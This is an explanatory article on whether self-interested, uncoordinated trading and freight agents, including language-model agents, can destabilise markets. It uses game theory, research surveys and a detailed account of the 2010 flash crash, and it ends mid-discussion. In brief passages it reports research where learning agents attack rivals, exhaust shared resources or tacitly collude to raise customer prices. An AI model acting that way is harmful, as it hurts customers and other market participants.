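# Can autonomous trading and logistics agents destabilise markets when nobody coordinates them?

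## What are trading and logistics agents, and who coordinates them?

A trading agent is a program that buys and sells assets for its owner without asking for approval of each order. A logistics agent does the same kind of job with goods, such as reordering a shop's stock, booking a truck for a load or choosing the truck's route. Simple programs like these have worked on stock exchanges and in warehouses for decades. Since about 2022, researchers and then companies have also built agents on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These agents take instructions in ordinary English.

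Each agent works for its owner's gain. Nobody gives them all a common plan, and agents with different owners mostly don't exchange messages. There is an old argument in economics and computer science that such a group can leave nearly all its members worse off, with prices that make little sense, crashes that take minutes, or markets where trading stops.

### How one sale moves a price

Most exchanges keep an order book, which is the list of standing offers to buy and sell against which they match new orders. Suppose the book for some share looks like this:

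| Offers to buy | Offers to sell |
|---|---|
| 100 shares at $9.99 | 100 shares at $10.01 |
| 200 shares at $9.98 | 200 shares at $10.02 |
| 300 shares at $9.95 | 300 shares at $10.03 |

Nothing trades yet, because no buyer offers as much as any seller wants. Now an agent sends an order to sell 500 shares immediately, at whatever price it can get. The exchange fills the order from the highest offer to buy downward: 100 shares at $9.99, then 200 at $9.98, then 200 at $9.95. The seller collects $4,985, or $9.97 a share on average. Without any news about the company, the best remaining offer to buy has fallen four cents to $9.95, which is also the last trade price that everyone else sees.

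Those four cents are the order's price impact, and they depend on the book as much as on the order. If every offer to buy had been ten times as large, buyers at $9.99 would have wanted 1,000 shares, enough to take the whole sale, and the best price would not have moved. Traders would call that market liquid. Liquidity is how much someone can trade quickly without moving the price far. In the thin book above, a sale of 700 shares would use up every offer to buy and leave 100 shares unsold until somebody posted a new offer.

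Much of this liquidity comes from market makers, traders who continually offer both to buy and to sell and earn the difference. A market maker that buys at $9.99 and sells at $10.01 makes two cents a share, but it loses money if the price falls before it can sell. If it buys 100 shares at $9.99 and can then only sell them at $9.95, it loses $4, which is the profit on 200 shares bought and resold. So when prices start to swing sharply, market makers tend to offer to trade fewer shares, quote further from the last price, or cancel their offers. If the offers at $9.99 and $9.98 both belonged to one market maker and it cancelled them, even the first share of the next sale would trade at $9.95. Withdrawals like this helped to deepen the flash crash of May 2010.

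Freight has no central order book, but buying a lot at once raises the price there too. Suppose six trucks near a port will take a load today, each at a slightly higher price than the last. If one shipper's agent books the five cheapest at once, the shipper pays more for the fifth than for the first, and the next shipper gets the most expensive truck or none.

### Three kinds of agent

The simplest agents follow fixed rules that a person wrote. A pension fund that wants to sell 100,000 shares without running through the buy orders all at once, as in the example, can give the order to a program that sells an equal slice every few minutes until the close. A warehouse program might follow the rule "when fewer than 40 boxes remain, order enough to get back to 100". Anyone who reads the rule can work out what one such program will do next, but it is much harder to work out how a thousand of them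 will affect each other.

Reinforcement learning replaces written rules with trial and error. The designer decides what the agent can observe, what it can do, and how to score the result. Over many thousands of rounds, training shifts the agent towards actions that scored well. An agent that sells large orders might observe the order book and the time left, choose how many shares to sell in the next minute, and be scored on the money raised. A routing agent for a delivery fleet might observe the traffic, choose a road, and score higher the sooner the van arrives. The designer doesn't write the resulting behaviour and may not be able to explain it. The behaviour also depends on how other traders or drivers acted during training, so it may work less well when they act differently. For example, a back road that was fast in training may not be fast once every other fleet's agent has found it.

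A language-model agent gets a goal in words. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration at Robinhood, a US broker with roughly 29 million customers. The user names the agent, picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and types something like "Buy $200 of Ford stock". More complex instructions can run indefinitely, such as checking the market every morning and trading if certain conditions hold. A freight agent might be told to move twenty pallets from Rotterdam to Milan by Friday for under €1,500. It would read hauliers' posted offers, write to a few of the hauliers, compare the replies and book one.

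Older machine-learning models in finance mostly only forecast prices or returns. *Agentic Trading*, a research survey by Xia, You and colleagues (2026), describes language-model agents that also place trades. An agent gathers prices, news and sometimes charts, retrieves what it stored about earlier trades, and reasons in text to a proposed action. It then checks that action against risk limits, sends the order, and stores the outcome in its memory. Some systems divide this work, such as TradingAgents, in which several language-model agents with different roles together decide what to trade and how much.

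Xia and colleagues collected 185 studies up to the end of September 2026. In 80 of them, the system issued trades and the researchers tested the consequences on past data, in a simulation, on a benchmark or in a live market. Only 47 of those 80 reported explicit transaction costs. A more serious limit is that tests on past data normally replay recorded prices, which do not react to the agent's orders. Such a test can show whether one agent would have made money, but it can't answer the disputed question of what happens when ten thousand agents trade against one another.

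### Efficiency, twice over, and stability

People who say that agents make markets "inefficient" can mean two quite different things.

Allocative efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that a market achieves. For example, three buyers might value an item at $12, $10 and $8, while three sellers can supply it at a cost of $7, $9 and $11. The best outcome is for the $12 and $10 buyers to trade with the $7 and $9 sellers, for a total gain of $6. The remaining pair should not trade, because the item would cost $11 to supply and be worth only $8 to the buyer. If the market stops after a single trade, between the $12 buyer and the $9 seller, the gain is $3 and allocative efficiency is 50%. In freight, the same kind of loss occurs when a truck drives home empty past a load that needs a truck.

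The other is price informativeness, meaning how closely prices reflect what people know about an asset's value. If everyone who had read the company's accounts would value the share at $10.00, the 500-share sale made its price slightly less informative, because it pushed the price down for reasons unrelated to the accounts.

A market can do well on one and badly on the other. If a market maker knows that a share is worth exactly $10 and offers to buy at $9 and sell at $11, the midpoint matches the share's value. But an owner who needs cash and would accept $9.80 won't sell at $9, and a buyer who would pay $10.30 won't buy at $11, so they lose the 50 cents they could have shared by trading.

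Stability is a separate matter, which concerns how far and how fast prices move without news, and whether people can still trade while that happens. A price that drops 10% and recovers within half an hour may be as informative as before by the end of the day, but anyone who sold at the bottom still got 10% less. A stable price can also be a bad one, as when sellers all demand far more than their costs and some buyers go without. Research showing that agents make prices more accurate therefore doesn't settle whether they make crashes more likely.

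### What "nobody coordinates them" rules out

Most securities markets have regulators, so "no central regulator" is literally false, but they have no director. The Securities and Exchange Commission writes and enforces rules for share trading in the United States, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) does so in Britain. These regulators set rules beforehand and punish breaches afterwards. Exchanges can pause trading for everyone when prices move too far, but they don't tell agents what to do when it resumes. No person or program knows what every agent intends and tells each one what to do next, as an air traffic controller does with arriving planes. The argument about uncoordinated agents requires only that markets lack such a director, which is true almost everywhere.

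"No communication" means that agents with different owners send each other no messages about their plans and make no agreements. They still see one another's prices, and often the order book and recent trades. The agent that sold 500 shares sent no messages, but every program watching that share can now react to the lower price. Two owners can also run the same model on the same data, and their agents may then make the same trade in the same second without any contact. The assumption still allows one owner's agents to communicate with each other, as the parts of TradingAgents do.

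Roberts wondered what would happen if trading agents began to confer and moved together into or out of some asset. They may not need to confer to move together. 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarised a banking example that Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, gave in September 2026. US current accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, while some online banks and investment platforms pay between 3.3% and 5%. If enough AI assistants compared rates all day and moved their owners' money to the best one, banks would lose a large pool of low-interest deposits that they use to make loans, even if no assistant knew that any other existed. Charles Scharf, who runs the bank Wells Fargo, called the fear completely overblown, because better rates have long been available and customers can already switch quickly online. Switching may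 be easy, but the 0.1% average suggests that a great many customers never do it, and an agent could do it for them.

Some markets come closer than others to having no coordinator. Shares and currencies trade across borders on many venues, each with its own supervisor, and no supervisor can halt trading on all of them. Crypto markets come closer still, because when one exchange stops trading a coin, others around the world keep trading it day and night. On a decentralised exchange, code on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) carries out the trades, and there may be no firm able to halt them. These exchanges now handle large volumes. Robinhood opened its own blockchain in July 2026, and by late October decentralised exchanges on it had handled more than $100 billion of trades, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the company's third-quarter results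 call.

The closest case in logistics is spot freight, where a shipper buys transport for a single load at the day's price instead of under a long-term contract. Spot freight has no trading pauses. Shippers and hauliers settle many rates in private, so agents there see less of each other's activity than agents on a stock exchange do.

### How far deployment has gone

The most detailed figures come from Britain. The Bank of England and the FCA published a survey of financial firms on 26 October 2026, and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported the results. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey, which included detailed questions on agents. Among those 105:

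- 80% used agents to support human decisions
- 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules
- 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, which need human approval for certain actions
- 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time

The groups overlap because one firm can run several agents. Two per cent of 105 firms is about two. The most common agents were for office productivity and coding. Even including plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of firms expected to have agents doing sensitive tasks such as executing trades or initiating payments.

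These figures are about AI and probably leave out older fixed-rule programs, such as those that split a pension fund's order into smaller trades, even though these also trade without anyone approving each step. The 2% figure therefore doesn't show how much trading is automatic. "Autonomy" is also an imprecise term. Banking Dive cited a June report from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. The most likely explanation for the gap is that acting within set rules counts as autonomy in one survey but not in the other.

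JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on a *Financial Times* report. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, found that human traders expected to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents and partly because relationships still matter. However, Almazora (2026), in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*, reported that large US banks were giving agents roles in trading, treasury and wealth management. The evidence suggests that most trading firms still use autonomous AI for research and other lower-risk work. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) nonetheless mentions the difficulty of controlling "multi-agent dynamics".

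Small investors have gone further than the professionals. Robinhood let customers connect their own agents in May 2026, and by 29 September more than 150,000 had opened agentic accounts (Robinhood, 2026). The company also said that agents "use Robinhood's tools" almost 30 million times a day. Agents almost certainly make fewer than 30 million transactions a day, the number Roberts inferred from this, because that would be about 200 trades per account and looking up a price presumably counts as using a tool.

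The money involved is small. Robinhood's chief executive told investors in October that agentic accounts held over $250 million of the nearly $400 billion on the platform, or about 0.06%. Robinhood has since built agents into its own app, and these need the customer's approval for each trade unless the customer turns that setting off. While the setting is on, the program is closer to an adviser than to an agent in the sense used here.

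Other brokers differ on whether to give agents access. eToro, Public and Coinbase let customers connect them. Charles Schwab, which holds more than thirty times as much in client assets as Robinhood ($13.3 trillion), blocks unauthorised agents that try to log in as a customer. It plans a controlled connection through which outside AI models could read balances and research but not transfer money. Citigroup does not let third-party agents log in to customer accounts or trade directly on its digital platform.

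## Why can agents that each serve their own interest make a market work badly?

An agent can do exactly what its owner asked and still help to leave everyone in the market worse off, its owner included. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Each agent chooses whatever pays its own owner most.
2. Some of its choices impose costs on other people that its owner doesn't bear.
3. No authority charges the owner for those costs.
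4. The agents can't make agreements that bind them.

If all four hold, the agents may settle into a Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing only its own choice. Depending on the payoffs, that equilibrium may be worse for every agent than another set of choices they could have made.

The costs that matter for the second premise are those without a matching gain for someone else. The 500-share sale in the earlier example pushed the price down by four cents, which hurts the next seller but helps the next buyer by the same amount. Suppose instead that a shipper's agent books three trucks for one load, because cancelling is free, and drops two of them an hour before pickup. Its owner has paid nothing for the spare trucks, but two drivers have lost a day's work and another shipper's pallets are still in the warehouse. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues,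 2025) gives a milder example, in which an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later.

Hammond and colleagues argue that even perfect alignment, where each AI agent does what its owner intends, doesn't prevent conflict if the owners' interests diverge. By "conflict" they mean any case where agents with partly overlapping goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none. Their examples include the rapid switching of bank deposits that Sløk described. They distinguish conflict from miscoordination, where agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together. They expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting each other. They see no such trend for conflict, which more capable agents may even make worse.

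### Two market makers in a falling market

A small example with invented payoffs shows the difference. Two market makers are quoting prices for a falling share. Each has to decide whether to stay or withdraw, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the payoff to one of them, and the other faces the same table.

| | The other stays | The other withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 2 | −2 |
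| Withdraw | 3 | 0 |

If both market makers stay, they share the sellers' orders and earn enough to cover the risk. If only one stays, it has to buy everything on offer while the price keeps dropping, so it loses 2. The one that withdraws gets its best outcome, because it can sell the shares it already holds to the one still buying. If both withdraw, neither earns anything.

Withdrawing is the better choice whatever the other program does, because it earns 3 instead of 2 if the other stays and 0 instead of −2 if the other withdraws. Both therefore withdraw and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had stayed. Neither has made a mistake, and a more intelligent program would make the same choice. The table also leaves out the investors who wanted to sell and can no longer find a buyer. Computer scientists who study traffic measure such losses with the price of anarchy, which is the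 total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable total cost.

If the market makers hold few shares, one that withdraws while the other stays has little to unload, and might earn 1 instead of 3. Staying would earn it 2, so both staying is then an equilibrium. Both withdrawing is still an equilibrium too, because a market maker that came back alone would lose 2.

Withdrawing is safer because its lowest payoff is 0, while staying can lose 2. Suppose one market maker thinks the other will stay with probability *p*. Its expected payoff is 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 2 if it stays and *p* if it withdraws, so staying is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. A market maker that thinks the other is equally likely to stay or withdraw should therefore withdraw, even though both would prefer that both stayed.

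The first game is a Prisoner's Dilemma and the second is a Stag Hunt. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) distinguish two motives for not cooperating, greed and fear. Greed is a motive when an agent gets more by leaving a partner who stays (3) than by staying too (2). Fear is a motive when an agent gets more by leaving with its partner (0) than by staying alone (−2). The first game has both motives, while the second has only fear because the 3 becomes a 1. Leibo and colleagues call both games social dilemmas. Only the first is a social dilemma in the narrower sense that each agent's best choice leaves all of them worse off than cooperation would.

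### Where a message would help

In the second game, a message could be enough to get both market makers to stay. If one announces that it will stay and the other believes it, the other's best reply is to stay too, and the first has no reason to go back on its word. But the message isn't perfect evidence, because a market maker that plans to withdraw gets 1 instead of 0 if the other stays, so it might send the same message.

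In the first game, promising to stay achieves nothing, because each market maker still gets 3 by withdrawing if the other stays. Somebody has to enforce the promise or change the payoffs. If an exchange fined each withdrawal, a fine between 1 and 2 would make the first game like the second, where staying together is an equilibrium but both can still withdraw for fear that the other will. Only a fine above 2 makes staying the better choice whatever the other does. Letting the two market makers share their earnings equally would also work.

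So a lack of communication matters a good deal in the second game and hardly at all in the first. People who expect agents to solve the problem by talking to each other assume that greed is absent.

Agents can fail badly even when their interests agree completely. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an ambulance or fire engine, and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, but the failure came from the clashing conventions, and a much more capable model would have the same trouble unless it could find out in time what the other would do.

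The market makers in the first game might avoid the bad outcome without enforcement if both run the same model. Each might then reason that the other will probably choose as it does, which leaves only two real options, 2 for both or 0 for both. Hammond and colleagues note that some decision theorists defend this reasoning. It seems a weak thing to rely on in a market, because each agent would have to know what its rival runs, and an owner who learned that the rival's agent was going to stay could make an extra 1 by switching to an agent that leaves.

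### Agents that learn

So far the agents have known the payoffs. Most learning agents have to discover them while the other agents are doing the same.

Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind ran an early experiment with self-interested agents. In a game called Gathering, two agents earned a point for each apple they collected. Either could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the rival from the game for a while. Hitting the rival earned no points. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often if apples grew back slowly or if a hit removed the rival for a long time. When apples were plentiful, the agents mostly left each other alone. Nobody had programmed them to attack, and attacking helped them only by leaving them more apples.

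Agents with larger neural networks fired more, because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, where two wolves earned more by hunting together, larger networks led to more cooperation, because hunting together was harder to learn than hunting alone. Greater ability can therefore make agents either more or less cooperative. In markets, cancelling an offer is very simple, so more capable agents probably won't be much better at it. They might well be better at spotting a pension fund's large order and trading ahead of it, which takes skill.

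Each agent in these experiments treated the other as part of its surroundings, but those surroundings keep changing as the other agent learns. An estimate that was correct when the agent formed it can therefore be wrong by the time the agent acts on it.

The following example, again with invented numbers, shows the effect. Two agents play the second market-maker game using a simple form of Q-learning. Each agent keeps a running estimate of the payoff of each action and, in each round, takes the action with the higher estimate. It then moves that action's estimate a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received. At the start, both agents have correctly learned that if the other stays, staying yields 2 and withdrawing yields 1.

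Learning agents also sometimes try a random action, and the second agent happens to withdraw three times in a row. The first agent loses 2 each time, and its estimate for staying falls from 2 to 1.6, then 1.24, then 0.92. That is below its estimate of 1 for withdrawing, so it withdraws. The second agent has now gone back to staying, but it is alone, and after three losses it withdraws too. In the next round both earn 0, which lowers each agent's estimate for withdrawing to 0.9. Since 0.9 is just below 0.92, both return in the same round and the market recovers.

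If the second agent's estimate for staying starts at 1.9 instead of 2, and nothing else changes, the two agents no longer return at the same time. One returns, loses 2 and leaves, and a few rounds later the other does the same. After about fifty rounds, both have stopped returning unless another random try brings them back, even though the share is no riskier than in the first run.

Some groups of learning agents never settle on stable strategies. A single agent using Q-learning reaches the best policy under fairly mild conditions, but several agents using it can keep cycling between strategies. For example, if a fast trader profits by being on the same exchange as a slow one, and the slow one profits by being elsewhere, each will keep moving whenever it works out where the other is. Hammond and colleagues also cite work in which chaotic behaviour, where tiny initial differences lead to completely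 different results, becomes the norm as the number of learners grows. These results come mostly from small abstract games, and in 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no such behaviour in the most advanced AI systems. Automated bidding in auctions is closer to real markets. Even in auctions where honest bidding is supposed to be every bidder's best choice, the bidders' adjustments to one another can be unstable, and then they no longer bid what the item is worth to them.

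Learning doesn't reliably lead agents to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even when they play it repeatedly. In theory, two agents in a repeated game can sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate against defection. In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023) trained two independent learners on a repeated version in which each agent lost 1 per round if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. The pair settled on defection. In some pricing experiments, learning agents do learn to enforce cooperation with each other, and customers pay more as a result.

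Language-model agents can discuss fairness from the first round, but this hasn't reliably stopped them from exhausting shared resources. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a test in which groups of agents share a lake of fish, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and taking more now leaves less for later. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Those models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. Whether greater capability helps depends on which of the two market-maker games a situation resembles.

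### Traders that choose prices at random

The strongest evidence against the argument comes from traders that cannot pursue any goal. Newspapers blamed the 1987 stock market crash on program trading. The economist Shyam Sunder was sceptical and set up a university course on how such programs work. *The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) describes a market in which six students acted as buyers and six as sellers. Each buyer knew only their own value for each unit, and each seller knew only their own cost. The students later wrote programs to trade for them and asked Sunder to write one they could compete against.

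Sunder and a colleague, Dan Gode, wrote a trading strategy in one line of code. A seller asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer offered a random price between zero and its value. The program had no memory and didn't learn. Twelve copies of it achieved an allocative efficiency of about 99%, practically the same as the students achieved trading by hand. Gode and Sunder assumed they had made a programming error and spent months looking for it, but none of the many errors they found changed the result.

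Gode and Sunder published their study in 1993, using five different patterns of supply and demand. They also tested random traders that could offer any price from 1 to 200, even one that would lose them money. These traders achieved roughly 90% of the possible gains from trade, and their prices never settled. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reviews the study and the research that followed.

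The earlier example, with buyers at $12, $10 and $8 and sellers at $7, $9 and $11, helps to explain why random offers work so well. A ban on loss-making offers prevents the $8 buyer from trading with the $11 seller, but the $8 buyer can still get the $7 seller's item. If the $12 buyer then takes the $9 seller's item, the $10 buyer has only the $11 seller left, and the total gain is $4 instead of $6. The exchange makes this less likely by giving priority to the highest offer, which favours the buyers who value the item most without anyone having to know who they are. The $12 buyer, picking a random price up to $12, offers more than $8 a third of the time, and the $8 buyer never does.

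In later work, Gode and Sunder calculated how much each rule contributes to efficiency when traders bid at random. If nothing ranks the offers by price, efficiency can fall close to zero. Making offers binding and giving priority to the best price guarantees an average of at least 75%, whatever the pattern of supply and demand. Letting both buyers and sellers name prices raises that to 81% if traders can keep making new offers, but the figure is only 50% if the market closes after one round. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of research on how markets are organised, concludes that good rules matter even more with software traders when nobody can see what they are aiming at.

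This is a serious objection, because a market that achieves 99% of the gains when traders choose prices at random seems unlikely to be ruined by a little selfishness. But the result has limits, and several of them matter for trading agents.

The harshest criticism comes from Gjerstad and Shachat's *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, which showed that prices in the random market never really settle. The typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53, compared with 1.70 for human traders and 1.74 for a program with a simple way of learning from past offers. Allocative efficiency can therefore be excellent while prices remain volatile.

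Gjerstad and Shachat also objected to calling the ban on loss-making offers a market rule. An exchange can check that a buyer has the money, but it can't know what the item is worth to the buyer, so it can't stop the buyer from paying more than that. The ban is a minimal form of self-interest that Gode and Sunder built into the traders. Sunder regards it as so weak that it hardly differs from a budget. Gjerstad and Shachat have the stronger argument, and it matters in practice because if a language-model agent misreads how much its owner wants to pay, the exchange will still carry out the bad trade.

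Other limits appear when the market changes. Ladley describes a replication in which Cliff and Bruten found that random traders imitate real markets well only when supply and demand are roughly symmetrical. Efficiency also drops when traders can operate in several linked markets and hold stock between them, as with shares that trade on many exchanges.

The biggest limit is that Gode and Sunder's traders bought items that had a fixed value to each buyer and could not be resold. A share's value to a buyer depends partly on what others will pay for it later. Duffy and Ünver, whose work Ladley also covers, built a market in an asset that paid dividends for a limited time, so its true value fell steadily. Their traders were nearly as simple as Gode and Sunder's, except that their offers were weighted towards earlier prices. The price rose well above the asset's value and then crashed, much as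 it does when people trade in the same market. So almost mindless traders can produce either an efficient market or a crash, depending on what they trade.

It is also unclear that newer agents would do as well as random ones. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) makes the point that there was no reason to assume in advance that language models would find the efficient outcome as people do. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports experiments in which language-model traders achieved these shares of the possible gains:

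| Type of market | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|
| Call market, which collects offers and matches them together | 88.6% |
| Continuous double auction, the kind Gode and Sunder used | 71.5% |
| Sellers post prices | 66.5% |
| Buyers post prices | 66.2% |
| Bargaining in pairs | 56.4% |

The 71.5% isn't directly comparable with Gode and Sunder's 99%, because these markets were small. Only three trades per period were worth making, so missing one lost a large share of the possible gains, and in the double auction the agents made 2.42 trades on average. Still, the same models captured more than 1.5 times as much of the possible gains in the best type of market as in the worst, which supports the idea that a market's rules account for much of how well it works. This is also bad news for freight, because an agent that writes to a few hauliers and haggles over a price is working in something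 like the market in the last row.

### Ordinary days

A second objection comes from studies of real electronic markets, which often find that algorithmic trading improves liquidity. One of the best known, from 2011, is by the economists Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld, who used a change at the New York Stock Exchange. The exchange began automatically updating its published prices for some shares earlier than for others, which made algorithmic trading easier in those shares first. As algorithmic trading grew, the gap between the best buying and selling prices narrowed, particularly for large companies, even though each program served its owner's interest and nobody coordinated them.

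The market-maker example can accommodate this without changing the agents. Suppose that on a calm day each market maker still earns 2 if both stay, but one that stays alone earns 3 because it gets all the customers. One that withdraws earns 0. Staying is now the better choice whatever the other does, and competition between the two keeps their prices close together. Staying alone changes from the best outcome to the worst only when the share price starts to fall fast.

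Hendershott and his colleagues studied a period when share prices were generally rising, and they left open whether algorithmic traders are as helpful in a falling or turbulent market.

Uncoordinated, self-interested agents usually make a market work well when its rules are good, values are steady and plenty of traders are willing to trade. The danger comes when each agent's best move starts to depend on getting out before the others, and the agents that leave don't bear the losses from the trades that then fail to happen. A market may spend only a few minutes a year in that state, so its average liquidity can look excellent until it happens.

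## What happened in the flash crash of 2010, and has it happened since?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell 5% to 6% in a few minutes, then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. No news could explain either move. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, dropped nearly 1,000 points but finished the day 348 points down. Investigators later reconstructed the crash almost trade by trade, but economists still disagree about what caused it.

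The standard account comes from the staff of two regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures markets. They published their findings on 30 September 2010, and MarketWatch printed an edited summary in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). According to the staff, trading broke down twice on the afternoon of the crash, first in a futures contract called the E-mini and then in hundreds of individual shares and funds.

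An E-mini gains $50 for each one-point rise in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, and loses $50 for each one-point fall. With the index around 1,100, owning one contract was much like owning $55,000 of shares. E-minis trade only on CME Group's electronic exchange in Chicago. Investors can make nearly the same bet by buying SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the index and trades on the stock exchanges. Arbitrageurs keep the two prices close together by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other at the same moment.

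### A very large order

Worries about government debt in Europe, especially in Greece, had unsettled markets from the start of the day. By 2:30 p.m. in New York the Dow was down about 2.5%, and buyers were becoming scarce. Offers to buy in the E-mini's order book had fallen from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The staff didn't name the seller, but it was Waddell & Reed, a company in Kansas. CME Group (2010) described the sale as a hedge for part of a $75 billion portfolio. If share prices fell, the company would lose money on its shares but make some back on the futures.

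Waddell & Reed also set the program to aim to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. If traders exchanged 50,000 contracts in one minute, the program would aim to sell about 4,500 in the next. It would therefore sell slowly when the market was quiet, but it sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale at least as large, the company had used human traders along with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

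### Four and a half minutes

The first buyers probably included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very often, hold positions briefly and compete on speed. They built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they were normally willing to own. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, competing with Waddell & Reed for the same few buyers. Because they constantly buy and resell, they also traded nearly 140,000 contracts in those minutes, a third of all trading.

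The selling program counted all of this as volume and sped up. If two high-frequency traders pass one contract back and forth a hundred times in a minute, volume goes up by 100 and the program tries to sell nine more contracts, even though nobody has bought anything to keep. The staff concluded that high volume is an unreliable guide to liquidity, especially when prices are swinging.

The E-mini lost about 3% in those four minutes. Arbitrageurs who bought the cheaper futures sold SPY or individual shares at the same time, so SPY lost about 3% too.

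Then, in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The staff compared this to a game of hot potato. The trades were worth roughly $1.4 billion, while the remaining offers to buy in the order book totalled about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The price fell another 1.7% in about 15 seconds.

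At 2:45:28 the exchange's system automatically stopped trading for five seconds, as it does whenever the next trade would move the price by more than six index points. Within the last second before the pause, the E-mini had dropped from 1,062 to 1,056, and the next trade would have taken off another 6.5 points. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and five seconds later the price started to climb. By 3:06 it was 1,123.75, almost back to the 1,127.75 it had been when Waddell & Reed began selling. These prices are from *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010).

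Waddell & Reed's program sold about 35,000 contracts as the price fell and the other 40,000 during the first part of the recovery, finishing by about 2:51. It sold roughly 2,700 a minute before the pause and 7,000 a minute afterwards, while the price was rising. By then, buyers who meant to keep what they bought had returned. They bought more than 110,000 contracts in the 23 minutes after the pause, compared with about 50,000 in the 13 minutes before it. The size of the order therefore can't explain the crash without some reason why so few people would buy as the price fell.

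### Shares for one cent

The index was already recovering when individual shares began to collapse. Many market makers had set their programs to stop automatically if prices moved too far, and at about 2:45 a large number of these programs stopped. People at each firm then had to decide whether to restart them.

Trading firms told investigators they had worried that prices might be wrong because of a data fault, that their systems might not be able to handle so many orders, and that the exchanges might cancel some trades afterwards. A firm that bought 1,000 shares at $20 and resold them at $30 would owe 1,000 shares it didn't have if the exchange cancelled the purchase but not the sale. Because everything was falling at once, several firms also feared that a catastrophe had happened that they hadn't heard about yet.

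Some market makers quoted worse prices, some offered to trade fewer shares, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could keep up with only some of the stocks they traded. Most of the firms that normally fill small investors' orders themselves now sent them to the exchanges, which had few buyers left. Many of these were stop-loss orders, which instruct a broker to sell once the price drops to a certain level, so the fall triggered more of them.

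Market makers had to offer both to buy and to sell at all times. Firms that wanted to stop trading met this duty with "stub quotes", which were offers they never expected anyone to accept, such as to buy at one cent and to sell at $100,000. When the real offers ran out, orders to trade at any price reached the stub quotes. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) gives the example of the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50.

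Trades at extreme prices were rare. About 2 billion shares changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 98% of them within 10% of their 2:40 price. But over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 shares and funds, were made at prices at least 60% away from it. The exchanges agreed that evening to cancel all of these trades. An investor who had sold at 59% below the 2:40 price was left with the loss. Many firms complained to the investigators about the 60% cutoff and how the exchanges had chosen it, and said that not knowing which trades would be cancelled made them less willing to trade in a crisis.

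The market makers faced a choice close to the second market-maker game described earlier, in which fear is the only motive for leaving. Most of them would gladly have traded if they had known that the others would too. The staff pointed out that one firm's withdrawal may hardly matter, but many firms withdrawing together can stop a market from working.

### The dispute over causes

The day after the findings came out, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote in a statement titled *Crash Cart*, "There was no one culprit." Others wanted to identify a culprit, or at least to clear someone of blame.

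CME Group defended its customer, Waddell & Reed, the same day. It said the firm's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded on 6 May, and that more than half of them sold while the price was rising. In the three and a half minutes before the low point, when the price fell fastest, the firm made less than 5% of all sales.

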